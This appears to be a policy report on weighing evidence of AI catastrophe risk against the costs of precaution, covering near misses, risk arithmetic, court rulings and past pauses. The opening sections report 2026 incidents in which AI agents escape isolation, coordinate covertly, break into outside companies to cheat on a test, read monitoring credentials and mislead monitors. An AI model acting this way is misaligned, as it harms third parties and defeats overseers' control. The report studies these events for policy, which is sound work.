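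Some models recognise tests and behave better in them, which makes the results weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained a model to stop taking covert actions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

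### The agents that reached real systems

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. For much of the work it had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round both restrictions. Agents began leaving notes for each other in a piece of shared internal software, and one reached the internet on 26 May. Some staff noticed that month, but when heavy agent traffic crashed the software in early July, the people who dealt with the crash didn't know what the notes meant. They rebuilt the software, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

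By then OpenAI had restarted an unusually hard test of hacking skill. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents went looking for the answers, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later.

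Most of the agents already had the right answers by then. They had read that the test also checked how a solver found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version did not contain.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident for outsiders, one model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact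 had not noticed the break-ins.

Britain's AI Security Institute had the same trouble in late July. It found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. One model, Claude Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. One agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused, IT Brief UK reports. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the agents had not escaped from their test environment and the institute knew of no harm.

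Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and 10 in 122 is about one in 12, but neither figure is the chance that an AI agent will misbehave. Anthropic counted every run that might have had internet access, most of which probably had none. The British institute counted runs of a single exercise that turned out to invite the behaviour. Government officials who quote either number should say which runs it is based on.

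### How to read a near miss

A near miss can mean that the defences work or that they nearly failed. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals of shuttle booster rockets on earlier flights. Managers took the safe landings as a sign that there was margin to spare. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, objected that the damage was a clue that something was wrong, since nobody had designed the seals to erode.

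American nuclear regulators have a more exact method. Since 1979 they have estimated, for each serious malfunction at a power plant, the chance that it would have gone on to melt the reactor core. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents reach outside systems six times a year and each event has one chance in 1,000 of growing into a loss of control. The yearly risk is then about 0.6%. Officials can count the events, but the one-in-1,000 chance is a guess, and the result depends on it just as much.

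AI developers, unlike crash investigators, can rerun a near miss. In July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models' written reasoning treated the internet as a simulation. It was reassured that one model had stopped when it found its target was real. But when Anthropic later replayed the runs from various points, that model carried on attacking in most replays. Claude Mythos 5 went ahead even when researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as misalignment, made up of biased reasoning and recklessness.

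Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the setting was a simulation, so it is unclear what they would do on the real internet. In the real case, Mythos 5 behaved badly on real systems while its reasoning called them a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. That reasoning also misled one of the automated monitors that Anthropic tried out afterwards.

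In August, while gathering records for outside investigators, Anthropic found another case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The number of known near misses depends on who searches and how thoroughly, much like the number of known incidents.

### Which steps were there

| Step toward a loss of control | OpenAI's agents | Claude in Anthropic's tests |
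|---|---|---|
| Get past a barrier meant to contain them | Yes | No, somebody had left the connection open |
| Break into outside systems | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate without instructions to do so | Yes | No |
| Pursue something beyond the assigned task | Partly, as some gathered access for the group | No |
| Regain access after people cut it off | Yes, once | No |
| Run copies of themselves on computers their developer does not control | None reported | No |
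| Resist a shutdown | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI calls its case a "warning shot", and the table supports that description better than it would for Anthropic's case. OpenAI's agents got through a barrier, pooled their work and returned after a repair, all of which a system would have to do to escape control. But they were trying to cheat on an exam, and the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could end the test. Nobody has yet seen an AI system try to keep itself running outside its developer's reach, the step that would turn a serious security breach into something much worse.

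In a later incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, the written argument for why the work was safe, that this could not happen and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

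*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case the agents found keys to government data, though they collected only public information. The pause was the second in three months, after a two-week one in August (Fortune, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards it has adopted since. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the lesson of the July incident was that isolated computing environments cannot contain such models by themselves.

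Reaching a chatbot is about as mild as an escape can be, so the pause is little evidence of how close anyone came to disaster. It does show that a developer with strong reasons to keep training had found a flaw in its own safety argument.

### Multiplying the steps

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a harm by listing the steps that lead to it and multiplying the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. American engineers developed it during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear industry relies on it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version in which assessors place each AI risk in a broad band, often a factor of ten wide, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind it. Assessors use bands because no failure data exist to support exact figures.

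The earlier example of a path to loss of control had three steps, with a combined probability of 3% over five years. Suppose the officials who wrote it also gave a plausible range for each step's probability.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets out and nobody notices for a day | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| It obtains computing power its developer does not control | 5% | 20% | 80% |
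| It evades shutdown for weeks and disrupts essential services | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 0.15% | 3% | 58% |

The bottom row shows the result if the officials were too optimistic about every step or too pessimistic about every step. If their errors are independent, some will cancel. The ranges extend above and below their centres by factors of about 1.6, 4 and 3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and independent errors then combine as √(ln²1.6 + ln²4 + ln²3), or 1.83, which is a factor of 6.2 either way. The result therefore runs from about 0.5% to 19%. The average over that range is about 5%, higher than the central 3%, because the range extends further above 3% than below it. Calculations of expected deaths should use the average.

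The events of 2026 make the first step almost certain. Setting its probability to 100% doubles the central estimate to 6%, but the range stays nearly as wide, from about 1% to 35%, because most of the uncertainty was in the other two steps. Officials will therefore learn very little from more reports of agents getting out. They would learn more by finding out whether a model could keep itself running elsewhere, or how fast companies can shut down an agent they have lost track of.

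The same events showed that the second step was badly worded. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, so they did obtain computing power that their developer didn't control, but they were no closer to surviving a shutdown. The step should have said that the model runs a copy of itself elsewhere. Flaws like this often go unnoticed until an event partly matches the step.

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known estimate of AI risk made by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. His six steps ran from people building AI systems that can plan and act to those systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070, and their probabilities multiplied to about 5%. Within about a year he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Long chains make it easy to get a small number, since ten steps at 50% each multiply to about 0.1%.

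Engineers can estimate a power grid's risk of failure by dividing it into components and looking up how often each one fails. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this is especially difficult with AI, because nobody can divide a neural network that way and an AI system may find a path to failure that the analysis left out. The method seems to have underestimated the risk even for nuclear reactors, which do not look for ways to fail. A 1975 US government study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have since reached roughly 20,000 years of operation in total, with five melted cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The study covered only two American designs, so the comparison is rough, but its estimate looks several times too low.

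### Where they agree and where they clash

The evidence is most consistent on hacking by AI agents. Tests found that models could break into networks, and in the near misses they broke into those of real companies without being asked. The first step of the causal chain has happened, and a minister can expect more such break-ins without relying on a forecast.

Results from written biology tests alarmed the forecasters, but a laboratory trial with human participants found little to support that alarm. Officials should give the trial more weight when assessing the risk from novices, because it measured something closer to the harm, but they should repeat it with current models before relying on it for long. Near misses deserve more weight than tests as evidence of how AI systems behave when nothing indicates that they are being checked, because the tests missed the problem at both OpenAI and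 Anthropic.

The sources differ most on the last steps toward catastrophe, for which there are no tests or near misses. Carlsmith's 5%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the worried group's 20% all rest on judgement about those steps. These estimates shouldn't be treated as independent evidence, because forecasters read the same test results and news reports as everyone else, and people who build causal chains fill in the hard steps by asking forecasters or guessing themselves. If a causal chain and a survey both give about 5%, officials should check whether the same few people supplied both numbers.

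## How much proof precaution requires

Even if officials broadly trust an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, they can't decide from that number alone whether to restrict anything. Most people would ignore a 1% chance of rain but refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. How much evidence a government needs depends on what it stands to lose, what it would give up by imposing the restriction, and how much of the danger the restriction would remove.

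### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that the harm happens if the government does nothing, and L the loss if it does. Let C be the cost of the restriction and r the share of the risk that it removes. Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the country pays C and still faces the remaining risk. The restriction is worth having if

C + (1 − r) × p × L < p × L

which simplifies to p × r × L > C. Dividing by r × L gives the break-even probability, C ÷ (r × L). Above it, restricting costs less on average than doing nothing.

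Suppose a restriction costs $10 billion and removes a fifth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. American regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the loss is comparable to about 770,000 deaths. The restriction breaks even if the probability of the loss is $10 billion ÷ (0.2 × $10 trillion), or 0.5%. A minister should therefore restrict if they think the chance is 1%, but not if they think it is 0.1%.

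| Share of the risk removed (r) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Doubling r, the share of the risk that a law would remove, halves the probability of catastrophe, p, that a government needs to justify the law. A tenfold mistake about r therefore matters as much as a tenfold mistake about p, yet people argue for years about the probability of an AI catastrophe and hardly discuss how much of the risk a given law would remove. That share is often small. For example, a British ban on training the largest models would remove little of the risk while American and Chinese companies train most of them.

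The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. If the restriction costs $10 billion a year, it costs $100 billion over a decade, and the break-even probability for the decade is 5%. Comparing one year's cost with ten years' risk makes the restriction look ten times cheaper than it is.

### The choice to wait

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but a minister can usually wait a year and decide then. Suppose a threat has a 10% probability of being real. Acting now costs 10 billion and ends the risk. If the threat is real and nobody acts, the country eventually suffers an irreversible loss of 1,000 billion. Never acting therefore has an expected cost of 100 billion, compared with a certain 10 billion for acting now.

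Suppose officials will learn for sure within a year whether the threat is real. If it is, there is a 30% chance that the loss strikes before they find out. The overall chance of that is 10% × 30%, or 3%, which adds 30 to the expected cost of waiting. There is a 7% chance that the threat is real but has not yet struck, in which case they pay 10 to end it, adding 0.7. Waiting therefore costs about 31 on average, three times as much as acting now. If the chance of an early strike is only 5%, waiting costs 5 + 0.95, or about 6, and is the better choice. The two choices cost the same when the chance of an early strike is one in eleven, or about 9%.

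This arithmetic makes waiting look better than it is, because a year of research seldom settles anything for certain. If the chance of an early strike is still 5%, but the research has only an even chance of giving an answer and officials act anyway without one, the expected loss from waiting is about 10.5, slightly more than from acting at once. Waiting is better only if the research has more than a 55% chance of succeeding. The need for more evidence is a good reason to wait only if somebody is gathering that evidence.

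A temporary pause can beat both. If it costs 2, prevents the loss for the year and allows time to find out whether the threat is real, the expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 3. But some pauses never end. If there were a 50% chance that the restriction would become permanent even after the threat proved unreal, the expected cost would rise to 7.5, which is worse than waiting when an early strike is unlikely.

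The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that an irreversible decision should require stronger justification, because it removes the chance to use what people learn later. That applies to entrenching laws as well as to releasing open-weight models.

### Demanding evidence first

Many opponents of early AI regulation want evidence before anyone passes an expensive law, though they don't deny the risks. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had urged the veto, arguing that there was little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to understand how much AI adds to existing risks before regulating it.

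Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the evidence regulators would need. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and no one can measure a harm that has not yet happened. Casper et al. point out that a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

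The tobacco comparison shows that industries misuse calls for evidence, but not that every such call is misuse. The complaint that five of the seventeen academics behind a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had industry ties it did not disclose is a reason to read the article warily, but its central claim is sensible. It asks for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal", which is roughly what the break-even formula gives. A rule that costs $100 million and removes 1% of the risk of a $10 trillion loss breaks even if the probability of that loss is 0.1%, and a rule that makes companies report near misses also improves the next estimate of the risk.

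So the two camps ought to agree about rules that produce information and impose little burden. Bommasani and colleagues recommended several kinds of "evidence-generating policy" to California, and Bommasani also led the 2024 article. The camps mainly disagree about burdensome measures taken while the evidence is still coming in, where the main question is how likely the harm is to occur before the evidence arrives.

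### Objections to the arithmetic

In the formula, the break-even probability falls towards zero as L grows, so anyone who can describe a bad enough catastrophe can justify any restriction. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates it with a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps raising the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

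Capping L helps only a little. If each person alive is valued at $13 million, the loss from human extinction is around $100 quadrillion. The $10 billion restriction would then break even at a probability of about one in two million, and nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to distinguish one in two million from one in 200 million.

Governments do better to treat speculative harms and speculative benefits alike. If a bare possibility of extinction counts in favour of banning a model, then the bare possibility that the model would have found the cure for a plague that kills everyone counts against it. Nobody has reason to think either possibility is larger, so they cancel out, leaving the dangers for which somebody can show a mechanism. Governments could also ignore very small probabilities, as the British risk register does below one in 100,000 a year, but officials can't safely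 discard such threats one at a time, because a hundred separate threats just under that line would together carry a risk of nearly 0.1% a year.

Most estimates of the risk from AI are far larger than this. The published researchers' median was 5%, and even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate gave 0.12%. The charge of mugging is fairer when someone cites extinction to defend a particular measure that would barely reduce the risk, such as a minor paperwork rule. If the risk is 5% and the rule would remove only a millionth of it, the chance that the rule prevents extinction is one in 20 million.

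The formula can be useful even when its inputs are invented, as they often are, because we only need to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. The probability of the three-step path to a loss of control ranged from about 0.5% to 19% over five years. If a loss of control would do $10 trillion of damage, a restriction that cost $10 billion over those years and removed a fifth of the risk would break even at 0.5%. It would be worthwhile across almost the whole range, and arguing about the exact figure would be a waste of time. If the restriction removed only 2% of the risk, the break-even point would be 5%, which is well inside the range, so better evidence could change the decision.

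People can still choose numbers to suit their conclusion, especially for L, because nobody knows how to price a permanent loss of control. Average losses also don't reflect the risk of ruin, as in Mamuji and Etkin's example of the two towns, and a government may reasonably pay more than the formula allows to avoid ruin.

**Restrictions create risks of their own.** After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut about half its nuclear reactors and burned more coal and gas. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. C should include such harms. If the $10 billion restriction also delayed medical research at an expected cost of $20 billion, its break-even probability would triple to 1.5%.

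A restriction can also make the threat worse. Suppose a ban in a careful country removed 30% of the worldwide risk but moved enough work to a careless country to add 40%. Then r is minus 10%, so no probability would justify the ban, and the more dangerous the technology, the worse the ban would be.

### Weak and strong precaution

Politicians and lawyers usually discuss this as the precautionary principle, which has two versions with little in common. The weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Almost nobody disputes this, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough to justify acting.

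The strong version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so that nobody may go ahead with a risky activity until they have shown it to be safe. A group of scientists and campaigners endorsed something close to this in the Wingspread Statement of 1998.

Cass Sunstein thinks the weak version of the precautionary principle is harmless and the strong version useless. He argues that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule that forbids unproven risks forbids every option. Regulators who applied it consistently would have to ban both nuclear reactors and the coal power that replaces them. The principle seems useful as a guide only because people notice some of the risks and forget the others.

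Sunstein accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, but a ban on AI could conceivably be catastrophic too. More usefully, the philosopher Daniel Steel would require the same standard of evidence, such as a well-supported mechanism, for the dangers of a precaution as for the dangers of the activity it restricts. Some precautions would then remain permissible, because most of their imagined side effects don't meet that standard.

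Drug regulation is the best practical answer to the objection that strong precaution causes paralysis. Since 1938, American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Patients wait longer for drugs that work, but companies still bring new drugs to market because they can meet the requirement through clinical trials. AI has no equivalent of the clinical trial. Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model could never escape control, so a law requiring such proof would amount to a ban of unknown length. Some campaigners want that, but politicians who call the requirement a safety test should be clear that they are proposing a ban.

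### What courts have demanded

Judges have differed a good deal on how much evidence precaution requires. The rulings in the table run from least to most demanding, but the order is approximate because they come from different legal systems.

| Ruling | Restriction | What officials had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer Animal Health (EU, 2002) | Antibiotic in animal feed | A scientific assessment that goes beyond conjecture | Upheld |
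| Ethyl (US, 1976) | Lead in petrol | A significant risk, judged by likelihood and severity together | Upheld |
| Hormones (WTO, 1998) | Beef from hormone-treated cattle | An assessment of the specific risk that the ban addresses | Ban broke trade rules |
| Benzene (US, 1980) | Benzene in workplaces | That a significant risk more likely than not exists at current exposures | Struck down |

Farmers fed animals virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to make them grow faster. European ministers withdrew its authorisation in 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. Pfizer sued, and the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all its claims, according to a case summary by UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency.

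The judges held that officials did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real. But a ban could not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", a phrase quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law. Officials first had to assess how likely and how serious the harm would be. They could overrule their own advisers if they gave scientific reasons of similar quality. Critics think this lets ministers pick whichever scientists they like.

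The EU banned beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a government may rely on a minority of respected scientists and need not show that the risk exceeds any particular size. But they ruled that a government can't rely on the theoretical doubt that always remains because science can't prove anything perfectly safe. The EU lost because most of its studies dealt with hormones in general and not with their residues in meat. One expert had estimated the danger at about one extra breast cancer in every million women, but he had not studied the residues himself. The EU kept the ban, and the United States imposed tariffs on $117 million of its exports a year.

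WTO rules on food safety also allow a provisional ban when the evidence is insufficient, as long as the government seeks more evidence and reviews the ban within a reasonable time. The EU had not relied on that rule in this case. Such a ban is close to the temporary pause in the arithmetic above, and the rule would be a sensible model for AI, though the agreement covers only food, animals and plants.

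In the Ethyl case, the American environmental regulator had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, although nobody had shown conclusively that lead from exhausts, as distinct from lead in paint and food, was making people ill. The appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four in 1976. The majority read a law against emissions that "will endanger" health as covering risk as well as proven harm. It reasoned that a less likely harm can be as dangerous as a more likely one if it is more severe, which in effect judges risks by p × L. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%.

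Four years later, by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The workplace safety regulator had cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million to 1, on the theory that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe. The leading opinion held that the regulator first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit. The justices did not require certainty or recorded deaths, and they allowed officials to make cautious assumptions. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant and that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant.

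The regulator then estimated that exposure over a working lifetime would kill 95 of every thousand workers at the old limit and about 10 at the new one. The lower limit did not take effect until 1987. The scientists William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that the delay would cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia. The Court was right that the regulator should have done the calculation, but the delay harmed workers.

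None of these rulings required an incident record for the exact harm. After the break-ins of 2026, officials could probably show that loss of control is more than conjecture, which would pass the Pfizer test. A ban on the most capable models would have more trouble under the WTO's test, which would require evidence about those models in particular. It would have the most trouble under the Benzene test, because experts' estimates of the risk run from about 0.1% to 20%, and a court could find the risk significant or not. Judges usually require less evidence when the government cites national security, as they did in most of the supplier cases. In ordinary regulation, American courts have become stricter since 2024, when the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

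### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or the DNA of viruses that cause cancer in animals. Nobody had fallen ill, but they feared that an altered gut bacterium would escape from a laboratory and spread.

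As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the pause. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the conference's guidelines influenced the rules of the American National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

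Researchers then tested the fear in a high-security laboratory by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice were much harder to infect this way than with the virus itself. Other work showed that the usual laboratory strain could hardly survive in the human gut. From 1979 the Institutes relaxed the rules in stages until most experiments were exempt. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

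The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments seems reasonable given what people knew then. In hindsight the danger was small, and James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, came to regret signing. The pause delayed a few experiments for about seven months, and the strict rules that followed slowed some laboratories for a few years. This gave biologists time to find out whether the danger was real before many laboratories had the technique. They could also do the tests without creating the thing they feared, and an agency had the authority and support to loosen the rules afterwards.

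The pause could prevent accidents by well-meaning scientists but not deliberate misuse, so its r for misuse was low. The Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and DNA, which may make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium, which does not currently exist, would consist entirely of mirror molecules.

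In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems, and the viruses that keep bacteria in check, recognise their targets largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. It could still find food, because some nutrients have no mirror form. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), most antibiotics would probably fail, and protecting every affected species would likely be impossible.

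This is strong precaution, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the organism. Sunstein's objection hardly applies, because giving up mirror bacteria seems to carry few risks of its own. Their main use would be to make mirror molecules, and according to WHO, chemists could probably make enough of those without the bacteria. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before changing their minds.

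The cost of a ban depends heavily on what it covers. For illustration, suppose that the loss is again $10 trillion and that any of these bans would halve the risk.

| What the ban covers | Cost (illustrative) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror organisms only | $1 billion | 0.02% |
| Mirror ribosomes too | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| All mirror molecules | $100 billion | 2% |

A ribosome is the cell's machine for building proteins. Scientists disagree most about building a mirror version, because it would make drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Stopping before that step might also remove more of the risk than the table assumes, since a rogue laboratory would have less to build on. A note of an expert meeting, published by the UK government (2025), warned that banning all mirror research could end useful work on medicines and materials,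 and urged a clear distinction between molecules and anything that can reproduce.

The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is weaker than the alarm about them suggests. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that computer simulations suggest few antibiotics would work against them, but that it is less certain whether they could evade immune defences. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), speakers disagreed about whether mirror cells would thrive in nature, and one thought it premature to decide on measures to reduce the risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test the immune question now, which they could do with mirror molecules and without building a cell. Biologists also used laboratory tests to settle the argument over recombinant DNA.

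*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts the creation of mirror life ten to 30 years away. Since it can't cause harm next year, delay would seem to make sense if acting later cost the same as acting now. If the threat has a 10% chance of being real, waiting to find out saves money only if acting afterwards costs less than ten times as much as acting today. Acting today would cost close to nothing, because the scientists who raised the alarm believe that nobody is trying to build a mirror bacterium, but it would cost considerably more once a company had half built a factory.

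No binding international rule forbids attempts to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and several American funders have said they won't pay for such attempts. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only lists them among projects open to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, then moving to government action. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for red lines well before anyone can build a mirror organism. An American and a Chinese arms control group jointly declared that nobody should ever create one, according to the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

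People who want a halt to frontier AI often cite Asilomar and, increasingly, mirror life. The restrictions in both cases cost little because hardly anyone yet depended on what they stopped. Suppose a year's ban on training more capable AI models cost the world $500 billion and removed a fifth of that year's risk of a $10 trillion loss. The ban would break even if the risk without it were 25%, or 2.5% if the loss were $100 trillion. Those who favour the ban have to defend a probability at least that high, or show that the ban would cost less or prevent more.

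## Triggers for restricting AI before harm occurs

The break-even formula shows how likely a harm must be to justify a restriction, but not which finding should make a minister act. Some people want governments to wait for harm, and some would act on theory alone. Others want to gather better evidence first, broaden what counts as evidence, or make society better able to withstand the harm. A trigger is a finding, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated measure. People who hold these different views can sometimes accept the same trigger while still disagreeing about how likely the harm is.

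### Waiting for harm

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

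When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, although people often cite the veto as a decision to wait for harm. He objected that the bill chose models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used, so a small model could be just as dangerous and escape the rules. Within four months, the Chinese company DeepSeek supported his objection by releasing a model that nearly matched the best American ones, using only a few per cent of the computation in SB 1047's threshold.

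But in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and it doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. Newsom seems to have minded a crude threshold much less when crossing it triggered lighter requirements.

The members of Congress who urged the veto argued more plainly for waiting. Their case, with the unstated steps filled in, is this:

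1. Safety rules have costs now, in slower research and fewer start-ups.
2. No advanced model has caused mass casualties.
3. If such harm is possible, smaller harms of the same kind will come first.
4. Lawmakers could act on the smaller harms in time to prevent the big one.

Most of the dispute is about whether smaller harms would come before a major one and whether anybody would act on them. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. Someone who favours waiting can answer that damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights were a warning, and that managers ignored it. That is fair, but it means waiting works only if officials are ready to act on warnings before anyone is hurt.

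Governments had a warning in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Nobody died, and ordinary computer-crime law may be a good enough response to break-ins of that size. But people who want to wait before restricting AI should now say which incident would justify restrictions, because waiting for the catastrophe itself means accepting the risk.

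### Acting on theory

Advocates of a pause or a ban expect decisive evidence to arrive too late to act on. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people had asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that no developer or state may cross.

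Governments have not agreed on triggers for restricting AI before harm occurs. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

The argument for restricting AI before any incident starts from the premise that advanced AIs may not be controllable and could pose risks on a global scale. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), which the Federation of American Scientists produced with the Future of Life Institute, sets out this premise. If nobody could undo a global loss of control, waiting for a clear case would mean acting too late. The argument for a ban also requires that countries can enforce it, because a ban that only the careful countries obey may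 raise the risk.

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on building superintelligence, because no one knows which training run would produce it. FAS adds that AI is difficult to regulate because it is general-purpose and mostly private, whereas earlier regimes such as nuclear non-proliferation dealt with particular technologies that began in government hands.

The best trigger is one that inspectors can check, such as the number of specialised chips used in training. Training the largest models takes warehouses full of these chips, which come from very few manufacturers and use as much electricity as a town. But developers need less computation each year for a given ability, as DeepSeek's example illustrates, so a threshold based on chips would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary businesses.

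The October 2025 statement's trigger for ending the ban is vague. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree, so it could continue as long as any sizeable group of them objects.

### Making the evidence first

Casper and colleagues divide rules into substantive ones, which limit what developers may do, and process ones, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify delaying a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules improve understanding.

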